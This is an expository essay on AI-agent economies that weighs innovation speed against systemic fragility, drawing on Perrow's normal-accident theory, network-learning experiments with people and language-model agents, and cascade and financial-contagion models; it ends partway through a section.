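# Coordination among AI agents: innovation speed and systemic fragility in autonomous economies

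## What an autonomous economy is and what the tradeoff claims

An autonomous economy is one in which software agents make and carry out many of the decisions and deal directly with one another. People still own the agents, set their goals and bear the gains and losses, but they do not approve each purchase, price change or payment. Programs have traded shares by themselves for decades. General-purpose AI agents are newer, and the same agent can negotiate a price, write software or plan an experiment. Some researchers hope that large numbers of such agents, adjusting to one another faster than people can follow, will bring new products and methods sooner. Some also fear that this arrangement will let a small mistake spread through the whole system before anyone can stop it. The tradeoff claim is that the speed and the danger have the same cause.

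A hotel booking illustrates the parts of an autonomous economy. A traveller asks a personal AI assistant for a room near the beach on a certain weekend, and no person does anything after that. The assistant acts as the buyer's agent and sends the request to several hotels' agents. One seller's agent checks its free rooms, compares rival hotels' prices and makes an offer. The buyer's agent looks up the seller's record and makes a lower bid, and the two agree on a price in between. A payment service verifies both parties and moves the money. Once the payment is confirmed, the seller's agent takes the room off the market, raises the price of the remaining rooms and orders extra cleaning from a contractor's agent.

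An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the next step. The software can also pause at set points for a person's approval, which is the main way to make an agent less autonomous.

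Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, whether through messages, prices, shared records or observation. The buyer's and seller's agents exchanged messages, but the seller's agent also adjusted to rival hotels that it never contacted. Coupling is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. Coupling in the booking is tight because one confirmation immediately changes the price of every remaining room. If the hotel's software collected requests overnight and a manager read them in the morning, the coupling would be loose and the manager would have time to notice something odd.

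Now suppose the seller's agent misreads a currency and lists its hotel's rooms at a tenth of their price. If only that hotel loses income, the failure is local. But suppose other hotels' agents track its prices and cut their own, and buyers' agents respond with a surge of bookings. The surge exceeds the payment service's fraud limits, so the service suspends all hotel payments, including those of hotels that never changed a price. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each failed part causes others to fail. Systemic fragility is the tendency of a system to lose its main function (here, matching guests to rooms and settling the bill) after a small or local shock.

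### From the second economy to the sandbox

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the autonomous economy its name. In *The second economy*, Arthur (2011) described systems he called autonomous because people may design them but do not directly take part in running them. His first example was airport check-in, where a passenger puts a card into a machine and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. Meanwhile, servers check the flight, the passenger's travel history and security status, the seat and lounge access, and they may shift the seating to balance the aircraft. His other example was freight passing through Rotterdam, where a radio scanner had replaced people with clipboards. The scanner registers each shipment, notifies depots along the route and changes the routing if necessary.

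Arthur also roughly estimated the size of the second economy. He credited digitisation with growth of about 2.4 per cent a year in American output. At that rate, output doubles in thirty years, so he reckoned that by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the whole physical economy of 1995. He extrapolated this from productivity statistics rather than counting what machines buy from one another, and he granted that people could dispute the figures.

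In *Where is technology taking the economy?* (2017), Arthur wrote of an "autonomous economy", and he had changed his mind about its main feature. He now thought it was external intelligence, the ability to size up a situation and act suitably, which had moved out of workers' heads and into algorithms that firms could combine. He had visited a Chinese company whose phone app lent money to people while they shopped. Some algorithms recognised the customer's voice, others fetched bank records, credit history and social-media profile, and others weighed the results and made an offer, all within seconds and without needing central direction. In both essays, Arthur worries about jobs and how income is shared, and he hardly mentions breakdown.

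*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by their origin and by how permeable their boundaries are. An economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it develops as a by-product of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability is how easily events among the agents affect the wider economy, and vice versa.

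Completely separated agents would be useless, since they could never, for example, book a real room. At the other extreme, an emergent and fully permeable sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem with complete separation, think events are heading roughly there. Partial barriers are also possible. One of their suggestions is a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a collapse in the agents' market would not spread directly to the wider economy. But permeability results from everyone's choices together, and no single firm or government sets it. A company that insulated its own agents would lose business to competitors that stayed connected.

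The same paper predicts that competition will increase the pace of bargaining. In its version of the hotel booking, two travellers' agents want the same room, and one gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on a later request. If such bargaining gets people better deals, they will want agents that bargain more often and faster, which the paper calls high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency share trading. It cites the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse that it attributes to automated trading, as a sign of what might spill out of a permeable sandbox. It also describes a possible benefit, in which research agents pay one another for instruments, data and simulations, much as grant committees allocate money now, but faster and in much smaller portions. The paper proposes a way of thinking about agent markets and does not measure one.

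Reid and colleagues add a practical reason why the boundary matters. They distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. On shared platforms and the open internet, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. In the hotel example, the firm whose agent misread the currency could correct its own listing, but it could not make the other hotels restore their prices or the payment service reopen.

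### Perrow's theory and the reply to it

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that a system's structure can cause its accidents. His encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, summarises the idea, which rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, for instance through feedback loops or through one component that serves several others. A system is tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, and it has little slack or room for substitution beyond what the designers built in.

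A university is Perrow's example of complexity without tight coupling. Its parts interact in many unplanned ways, but someone can replace an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled without being complex. When one part gives way, the rest may follow and nobody can isolate the damage, but people understand what is happening. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

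Perrow argues that some accidents in such plants are unavoidable. His reasoning is that nothing people build or run is perfect, so parts will fail. Designers know this and add alarms, buffers and backups. In a complex system, though, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way no one anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is loosely coupled, they have time to work out what is wrong, but if it is tightly coupled, the failure spreads first. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of them easily. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

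Perrow calls these accidents unavoidable, but he thinks they are rare. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster because he attributes them to large, avoidable mistakes. A disaster in a tightly coupled system therefore supports his theory only if there is evidence that the interaction caused the damage.

Perrow's explanation for why people build such systems is that tight coupling may be necessary for the most economical operation and the highest throughput. He reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones but are far less efficient. This is close to the tradeoff claim, but it concerns safety and output, not safety and innovation. Perrow also remarks that universities, which he places in the loosely coupled half of his chart, value unexpected interactions. If universities are the right model for discovery, an economy might get its new ideas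 from complexity and have little need for tight coupling.

The reply came from researchers who had studied organisations that did dangerous work but had good safety records. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this work at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. La Porte and Paula Consolini drew on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and fire-fighting teams, and concluded that some hazardous systems run with very few accidents. The school credited leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, authority for whoever is closest to the problem, constant training, and a habit of learning from near misses. Scott Sagan, who compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety*, thought the underlying assumption reasonable. *High reliability organizations* (2019) reproduces a passage in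 which he describes it as the belief that well-designed organisations can make up for known human frailties.

Sagan then used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, he found high-reliability theory inadequate. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), who belong to neither camp, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations in the high-reliability studies were not tightly coupled, an objection that seems hard to answer. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its landings. The record of these organisations is therefore weak evidence about systems that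 have no such slack.

Dulac and colleagues are just as critical of Perrow. They say his pessimism comes from treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also remove hazards, simplify systems and decouple their parts. They also argue that accidents can happen without a broken part, because components that all work as designed can still interact unsafely. This matters a good deal for software agents. In the hotel cascade, only one agent made an error, and the agents that cut their prices in response were working as designed.

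The high-reliability reply is also hard to apply to an autonomous economy because its remedies assume an organisation, with leaders who set priorities and staff who train together. A firm that runs all its own agents could imitate that, but it is unclear who would do so on the open internet.

### The claim and its rivals

Arguments about fast agent economies tend to conflate speed of action, strength of connection and similarity of agents. Speed of action is how soon an agent responds to a change, and strength of connection is how much a change in one agent alters what another does. Coupling in Perrow's sense includes some of both, but an agent can have one without the other. A buyer's agent that acts within milliseconds under a low spending limit is fast and weakly connected, while two banks that settle their entire balance once a day are slow and strongly connected. Agents can also be similar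 without being connected. A thousand hotel agents built on one model may all misread the same currency symbol on the same morning without exchanging a message. This is correlated behaviour, in which agents act alike because they share a model, data, a goal or a signal. It differs from herding, in which agents follow what others do and disregard their own information. Herding requires that agents can observe one another, so cutting connections would reduce it, but would not stop the hotel agents from misreading the currency symbol.

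In testable form, the tradeoff claim is that the conditions that raise innovation speed also raise the chance or size of systemic failure. Innovation speed is the rate at which new and useful products, methods or findings appear. It differs from the volume of activity, because agents can renegotiate the same room ten thousand times without producing anything new. It also differs from economic output as statisticians measure it. Arthur imagines an economy that supplies everyone's needs automatically and free of charge, and points out that its GDP would be zero.

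A useful quantity for studying failures is the spreading ratio, R, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. A cascade can grow when R is above 1 and tends to die out when R is below 1. The likelihood of failures and their size need to be considered separately, because a system that repairs hundreds of small faults a day might still collapse completely once in ten years.

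The claim would be wrong if some condition sped up innovation without changing the chance or size of failure. It would also be wrong if the dangerous conditions added nothing to innovation, because an economy could then remove them without slowing innovation. This second case is plausible because discovery requires both exploration (searching for new options) and exploitation (using the best known option), and agents that immediately copy every success may stop searching.

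One rival view is that good design removes the tradeoff. Dulac and colleagues hold that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals as tightly coupled ones. For agents this might mean modularity, which is building a system from parts that interact mostly internally and little with each other, or circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically halt or limit activity when it crosses a set threshold. If this view is right, how often equally inventive economies collapse should depend on how their builders divided them up. But Dulac and colleagues limit their claim to basic goals, and they concede that people choose tightly coupled designs because these often allow more functionality and efficiency. A defender of the tradeoff will say that innovation is part of what the simpler design gives up.

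Others would answer that faster agents also repair faults faster. Arthur called the second economy increasingly "self-healing", and his freight system, which reroutes shipments as conditions change, suggests what he meant. Speed by itself would then be neutral, because if faults spread twice as fast and agents also fix them twice as fast, a failure gets about as far as before and ends in half the time. This view assumes that repairs keep pace with faults and are correct. Dulac and colleagues observe that tightly coupled systems respond quickly to disturbances, but that the response may itself be disastrous.

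The remaining view holds that the danger comes from how similar the agents are, not how fast they act. Its closest support in Perrow is that he lists common-mode connections, where several parts depend on one component and fail with it, among the features of a complex system. An AI model that thousands of firms rent from one supplier looks like such a component. On this view, slow agents with a shared blind spot would still fail together, while fast agents built on different models would mostly fail one at a time. A test would hold speed and connection fixed, vary only how similar the agents are, and check whether large failures increase with similarity.

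## Simulations and experiments on how connection affects discovery

Many inventions combine things that already exist. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) gives the examples of a bench vise, which joins a screw to a lever, and a wheelbarrow, which joins a lever to a wheel. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this observation in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his theory, researchers make new ideas by pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. The number of possible pairs grows far faster than the number of ideas. Five ideas make 10 pairs, ten make 45, and twenty make 190. Weitzman concluded that an advanced economy would not run short of combinations, and that its growth would depend on how many it had the resources to work through.

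The same arithmetic suggests that sharing should speed up innovation. Suppose two firms know five ideas each and have none in common. Working apart, they can try 20 pairs between them. If they pool their ideas, they can try 45, and neither firm could have formed the extra 25 alone. AI agents that share every result immediately would reach those pairs sooner. But pooling adds nothing if both firms already know the same five ideas, and sharing tends to reduce the differences in knowledge that make it useful.

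In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March argued that a group has to choose how much to explore new ideas and how much to exploit what it already knows. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) associates independence and variety with exploring, and conformity and quick consensus with exploiting. In March's model, the members of an organisation learn its accepted beliefs while the organisation learns from whichever members know better. Organisations ended up knowing more when their members were slow to conform, because unusual beliefs lasted long enough for others to pick up the good ones.

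### How a well-connected group gets stuck

*The network structure of exploration and exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates agents who copy others more successful than themselves. Each possible solution is a string of ones and zeros with a payoff, which can be pictured as height on a landscape. On a smooth landscape, every upward step leads towards a single summit. A rugged landscape also has many lower peaks, where any small change reduces the payoff. Landscapes are rugged when the value of one part of a solution depends on the other parts. For example, the best tyre for a car depends on its weight and engine, so a designer who improves one part at a time can end up with a car that no single change will improve, even though a quite different car would be better.

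The agents start from random strings, according to *Problem Solving in Networks*, a working copy of the model on Modeling Commons. In each round, an agent looks at the solutions of the agents it is linked to and copies the best one if its payoff is higher than that of the agent's own solution. Otherwise, the agent changes a single digit of its own solution and keeps the change if the payoff rises. Lazer and Friedman tested this on different networks, including one in which every agent sees all the others and a lattice in which each agent sees only its nearest neighbours. On complex problems, the fully connected group was ahead early on, but the lattice overtook it in the long run.

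An example with a group of three shows why. If a designer can switch each of a product's three features on or off, there are eight possible designs.

| Design | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Agent A starts with design 110 (payoff 7), B with 010 (payoff 4) and C with 011 (payoff 5). If all three can see one another, B and C copy A in the first round, so everyone has 110. Changing one digit of 110 gives 010, 100 or 111, which all have lower payoffs, so no agent changes its design again. The group never finds 001, which has a payoff of 10.

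If the agents are instead arranged in a line, A and C each see only B. In the first round, B copies A as before. But C sees only B's 4, which is lower than its own 5, so it experiments. Changing one of its three digits leads to 001. If C picks that digit, B copies C in the next round and A copies B in the round after that. If C picks another, it will see B's new 7 and copy it, and the line gets stuck too. So the line has one chance in three of reaching 10, while the fully connected group has none. But the line starts more slowly if C's experiment fails, averaging 6.3 after one round compared with 7 for the fully connected group. Adding a fourth agent between B and C, also starting at 010, gives C a second try and raises the line's chance of reaching 10 to five in nine.

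The result depends on where the agents start, because copying does harm when an early payoff is a poor guide to the final one. If C had started with the highest payoff, the others would have joined it just below the right peak, and three agents experimenting there would probably have found 001 sooner than one.

### Experiments with people

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested the prediction on people in 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16, and found the opposite. The task was a game called Wildcat Wells, which *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes in full. For 15 rounds, players pick points on a map and learn how much each one earns them. They also see where three neighbours searched and what those neighbours earned. Every player has three neighbours in all eight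 networks. Only the arrangement of the links changes, so the average distance between two players ranges from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups with shorter average distances earned more, even on the complex maps.

He and colleagues also went back to the human data, which covered 232 games from 29 sessions. Each additional step of average distance was associated with a loss of 4.65 points, a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.010). But that calculation treats the games as independent, when they were played on only eight networks. Comparing the average for each network gave the same slope but weaker evidence (p = 0.082). From these numbers, I am fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but not its size.

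Derex and Boyd used a task in which discoveries build on one another. Players mixed a virtual remedy from six ingredients, three at a time, which allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these yielded new ingredients, A1 and B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. To go further, a group needed both A3 and B3. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students played in groups of six, with 72 trials each. In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone's remedies after each trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's work, though members occasionally switched pairs from trial 36 onwards.

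None of the fully connected groups found both A3 and B3. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups (58.3 per cent) found both, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups scored better at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials, about halfway through. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. This sped up progress along one path but made the first steps of the other look like wasted effort.

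Separation gave the pairs a chance to take different paths but did not guarantee that they would. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the work closest to real research and development, a set of 16 independent competitions in which data scientists searched for better solutions to complex statistical modelling problems. The competitions compared efficient networks, where information needs few steps to get from one member to another, with inefficient ones. The inefficient networks won all 16, on both the best solution found and the average quality across the group, which is unlikely to be luck. But the participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own, as Lazer and Friedman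 had assumed.

Contact can also be limited by making it intermittent. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) found that groups in intermittent contact can do better than groups in constant contact, which He and colleagues attribute to members going back to exploring independently. Derex and Boyd's pairs also spent time apart before they mixed. If the benefit comes from time apart, agents could share everything at intervals and would not need a permanent barrier.

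### Why the results disagree

Derex and Boyd think their result differs from Mason and Watts's because the tasks differ. On the Wildcat Wells map, a player can jump from any point to any other, so a group on a poor peak can always reach a better one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, a player has to find A1 and A2 before A3. Once a group has gone some way down one path, the early steps of the other are worth less than what it already has. Technology seems more like the remedy game, since nobody could have invented the jet airliner before the wing. But many commercial problems are more like the map. An agent looking for the best price for a hotel room, for example, can try any price tomorrow.

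Another explanation is that the best network depends on how people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated 100 agents searching for strings of 15 digits on the same landscape under two copying rules. An agent looks at three contacts and considers either the solution with the highest payoff (the first rule) or the one that most of the three have (the second). It switches only if that solution beats its own, and otherwise it experiments by changing one digit. Copying the best solution favoured inefficient networks, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, while copying the majority favoured efficient networks, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Across ten networks, the correlation between a network's diameter (the longest distance between any two members) and its average payoff was 0.83 under the first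 rule and −0.77 under the second.

The majority rule works because it delays copying. When an agent's three contacts all have different solutions, there is no majority to copy, and the agent experiments instead. Nearly all solutions differ at the start, so nearly every agent experiments. A solution begins to spread only after several agents have reached it, and by then it is more likely to be good. A dense network then helps spread it to the rest. On complex problems, agents following the majority did better than agents copying the best in every network that Barkoczi and Galesic tested.

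Mason and Watts's players may have followed a majority rule. Barkoczi and Galesic say they do not know exactly what the players did, but they point out that the players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbours shared. This is consistent with a majority rule but does not prove it. The number of links does not determine how strongly agents affect one another, which is the important point for the tradeoff claim. An agent can watch a hundred others and still be slow to follow any of them, and this combination was the most inventive in these simulations.

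Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, study what agents share over their links. Each of their 16 simulated agents has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some solutions that other agents in the same position would miss. An agent can copy a neighbour's solution, or it can collaborate by asking its neighbours what they would try in its position. Agents that only copied did better in a line than in a fully connected network, while agents that only collaborated did better in the fully connected network.

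Akçakır and colleagues also report that copying raised the average quality of a group's solutions but made its best solution worse than what the same agents would have found working alone. The average matters for a hive gathering food, while an engineering team needs one good design. Innovation in an economy needs both, because someone has to find a new method before others can adopt it. They therefore suggest collaborating first and copying later. However, their copying agents always take the best visible solution, so the warning about copying may not apply to agents that copy more cautiously.

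In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied the structure of 16-person networks and found that dense clusters led people to gather more diverse information but produce less diverse theories about it. A group still collecting facts might therefore want closer contact than a group trying to explain them.

### Groups of AI agents

He and colleagues repeated the Wildcat Wells game in 2026 with AI agents instead of people. They put 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download, on the same eight networks. Each copy received the game's rules, its own history and the histories of its three neighbours, and chose a point on a 101-by-101 grid. The groups played 480 games on 60 new landscapes with three levels of difficulty.

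Agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, although they had exchanged nothing. This is a clear case of correlated behaviour, and it wasted the first round, since sixteen agents learned the height of a single point. The shape of the network then made no detectable difference to what the groups earned.

The researchers added one sentence to the first-round instructions, telling each agent to choose its first point at random. Average earnings over the game rose by 9.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The pattern seen in humans also reappeared, with earnings falling by 1.37 points for each additional step of average distance in the network. But the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points, which is less than a third of the gain from random first choices. By the last round, the networks no longer differed.

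So the human result recurs among these agents only if someone first makes them behave differently from one another. He and colleagues also looked for the reversal that Lazer and Friedman predicted, in which inefficient networks perform better on the harder landscapes, and found no sign of it. Its absence is less surprising given that the task allows the same freedom to jump that Derex and Boyd blamed for the result with people.

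The AI agents copied their neighbours more than people did, often with little regard for how much the neighbour's choice had earned. He and colleagues counted a move as copying if it landed within three grid units of a neighbour's previous choice. By that measure, agents with random starts copied in 86 per cent of moves, agents with default instructions in 77 per cent, and people in 54 per cent. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but this link was much weaker among the AI agents (0.42 with random starts and 0.25 with default instructions). By the end of a game, the typical distance between two agents had shrunk to 2 or 3 grid units, compared with 10 for people.

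Software can do this kind of search well. He and colleagues also ran groups of agents that used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that estimates the payoff of untried points and weighs each estimate against its uncertainty. These groups came within a point of the maximum in 91 to 99 per cent of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 62 to 76 per cent for language-model groups with random starts and 25 to 54 per cent for those without. All of the language-model results come from one model with one set of instructions, at medium reasoning effort. A stronger model might spread out without prompting, or it might choose the centre just as reliably.

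The other 2026 study, *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues), examines what agents should share rather than whom they should be linked to. It uses a game built from Little Alchemy 2, an online puzzle in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. There are 720 elements, and every agent starts with four. The group's score is the number of different elements it has discovered. This is close to Weitzman's picture, since each discovery becomes an ingredient for further ones.

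The main agents in this study use a mathematical model of how people play, rather than a language model, and favour combinations likely to yield useful ingredients. Ten of them play for 150 steps. A sharing rule determines which past attempts each agent hears about, up to 20 per step. An agent can use an element it hears about for only one step, and it keeps only the elements it has made itself.

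Colas and colleagues first tested five conventional sharing rules, which ranged from no sharing, through fixed pairs and random networks, to as much random sharing as the limit allowed. Agents ended with between 66 and 70 elements under all five, so changing who talked to whom and how much made very little difference in this game. The researchers then had a language model write new sharing rules as short programs, tested each in simulation, and had the model revise the better ones. Agents using the best new rule found 37 per cent more elements than those using the best conventional rule, and the best rules from the five separate searches averaged 33 per cent more.

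The new rules could use information about what every agent already knew. Several shared only elements that few agents had. Others sent an agent recipes for which it already had one ingredient, or failed combinations that it could repeat. Some divided the agents into specialist groups that shared mostly among themselves at first and with other groups later, similar to the approach that worked for Derex and Boyd's students.

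To test whether the choice of content mattered, Colas and colleagues replayed the schedule of each successful rule, with the same agents sending the same number of messages at the same times, but picked the shared items at random. The average score fell from 88 elements to 67, about what agents achieved without sharing. How much the agents shared had no measurable relation to how many elements they found. These results suggest that studies that vary only the network may be changing the wrong variable.

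Language models appeared only in a test of whether the rules would transfer to another kind of agent. Groups of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 per cent more elements with the new rules than with the conventional ones, about half the original advantage. Nobody has yet tried the rules on people. The rules also require a coordinator that can read every agent's memory. A single firm could arrange this for its own agents, but competing firms would probably not allow it.

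There is less evidence on whether partial connection helps language models as it helped Derex and Boyd's students. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eleni Nisioti and others in which groups of language models with changing connections outperformed fully connected ones. That agrees with the human result, but one study is weak evidence for a general rule about AI agents.

### From games to an economy

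Experiments can isolate the effect of connection more cleanly than economic history can. In Derex and Boyd's study, the fully connected and partly connected students had the same ingredients and the same number of trials, so the difference in their discoveries must come from the contact between them or from chance. The result contradicts the simplest version of the tradeoff claim, that every reduction in connection reduces innovation. When discoveries build on one another, removing some connections from a highly connected group can make it more inventive.

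How many links to remove is less clear. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, modelled a range of networks and found that the best under some conditions could be the worst under others, depending on the size of the group, the density of its links and the way discoveries spread. Chance affected the outcome as much as structure did. Derex and Boyd add that their students could copy an ingredient effortlessly, whereas outside the laboratory a small isolated group can lose skills and have no one to relearn them from. They therefore expect an intermediate level of connection to work best.

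Games also give players an immediate and correct score, which inventors lack. A firm may wait a year to learn whether a new product was a good idea, and by then a rival's product may have changed the answer. Agents in an economy would sometimes copy something that only appeared to succeed, which can't happen in any of these tasks. The players also couldn't keep a discovery secret or charge for it, as firms do. Records of what AI agents contribute to actual research, for example at AI laboratories, would be better evidence on these points than any game.

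None of these studies varied how fast the agents act. They measure time in rounds, so agents that work twice as fast would have the same successes and get stuck in the same places in half the time. In the models, discovery suffers when everyone agrees after too few rounds of independent search. Fast agents could use their speed to run more of these rounds, or to search in many separate groups and compare the results at the end. In principle, an economy could therefore limit how readily its agents copy one another without slowing them down.

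Firms seem unlikely to choose looser ties, because the well-connected groups were ahead at first. In the remedy game the lead lasted for about half of the trials, and a firm that trails its competitors for that long may not survive to benefit later. Each firm could therefore have good reason to keep its agents closely connected, even if the firms together would invent more with looser ties.

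## Mathematical models of how a local error becomes a systemic failure

The simplest model of a spreading failure uses only the spreading ratio R, the average number of further errors that each error causes. Suppose one hotel agent misreads a price, R is 2, and each step takes a minute. After ten minutes there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 errors. If the agents react twice as fast, twenty steps fit into the same ten minutes and the total is 2,097,151. But if R is 0.5, the average total stays below 2, however many steps there are.

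The total number of errors after n steps is (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1). One error can lead to many even below the threshold of R = 1, where the total approaches 1/(1 − R), which is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

Whether faster agents raise R, the average number of new errors each error causes, depends on how quickly errors are repaired. Suppose a faulty agent causes 0.8 errors a minute and takes a minute on average to repair, so R is 0.8. If the agents double their speed and repairs still take a minute, R rises to 1.6 and a cascade can grow. If repairs also take half as long, R stays at 0.8 and the cascade ends sooner. Arthur's hope for a self-healing economy rests on this arithmetic. When R is above 1, however, speed does harm even if repairs keep pace, because someone outside the system may have to stop the cascade. If R is 2 and each round of errors takes a minute, a person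 who needs ten minutes to intervene would face a total of 2,047 errors. If each round takes half a minute, the total would be about two million.

R is an average, so whether a particular error spreads also depends on chance. If each failure hits a random number of other agents, the probability z that a single error grows into a large cascade satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). In a large random network, z is also the share of agents that a large cascade reaches. Both are 18 per cent at R = 1.1, 58 per cent at R = 1.5 and 80 per cent at R = 2. At R = 1.1, about four errors in five die out, so an operator could see a long run of harmless errors before one takes down nearly a fifth of the system.

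*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes a similar effect in systems under constant random shocks. Halving the force that pulls such a system back to normal doubles both the variance of its swings and its recovery time. Bouchaud also discusses models in which an economy drifts towards the edge of instability by itself. An economy of AI agents could plausibly drift this way if firms keep removing slack for as long as nothing goes wrong. Bouchaud calls such models scenarios rather than calibrated theories, and says that there is no "smoking gun" for them in the data.

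### Thresholds and the number of links

In the threshold model that Duncan Watts published in 2002, an agent fails once a set fraction of its contacts has failed. As *Local cascades induced global contagion* recounts, Watts called an agent vulnerable if a single failed contact is enough to tip it. The same rule would apply to a hotel agent that cuts its price when a fifth of the rivals it tracks have done so. If it tracks four rivals, it follows after one price cut, because one is a quarter of four. If it tracks ten, it waits for two. Adding links therefore lets each agent influence more of the others but also makes it harder to tip.

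*Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives Watts's condition for a large cascade in a random network, and it amounts to R = 1, where

R = Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) P(k) / z.

Here z is the average number of links (not the chance z above), P(k) is the share of agents with k links, and ρ(k) is the share of those agents that are vulnerable. The formula comes from following a random link from a failed agent. Agents with more links are more likely to be at the other end, so the chance of reaching one with k links is kP(k)/z. If that agent is vulnerable, it fails and can pass the failure on through its k − 1 other links.

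With a threshold of one fifth, agents with up to five links are vulnerable. The formula then gives these values for a random network:

| Average number of links | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.98 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

A single error can set off a large cascade only when agents average between just over one link and just under six. Below that range the network is split into disconnected pieces, and above it hardly any agent is vulnerable. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes the same range. The simplest form of the tradeoff claim, that every added link adds danger, is therefore false in this model.

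According to *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks*, Watts found that a network is more stable when its members differ in how many links they have, but less stable when they differ in their thresholds. A mixed population of agents is therefore not automatically safer, because some members may tip very easily and start a cascade that the others join.

The safety of a dense network also depends on errors arriving one at a time. Suppose every agent in a large random network has ten contacts and fails once two of those contacts have failed. A single failure does not spread. If half a per cent of the agents, scattered at random, fail at once, the total stops at about 0.7 per cent. If 1 per cent fail at once, the whole network fails, even though its links and speed are unchanged.

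### Losses that pass between banks

Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, its lenders lose money. In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010), Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia applied Watts's approach to these loans. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, and can lose 4 before it fails. If it has lent equally to four banks and one repays nothing, it loses 5 and fails. With ten equal borrowers, it would lose 2 and survive. Gai and Kapadia call the resulting system robust yet fragile because failures seldom spread but can reach nearly every bank when they do. A long record without a crisis is therefore weak evidence that a highly connected system is safe.

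Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense links between banks absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Suppose ten equal banks each owe 200 to other banks, and each can lose 10 before it fails. One bank makes a bad investment and leaves some of its debts unpaid. Any bank that fails as a result passes on the part of its loss above 10.

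| Debts left unpaid | Others that fail if the banks lend in a circle | If they lend within two groups of five | If every bank lends to every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 180 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

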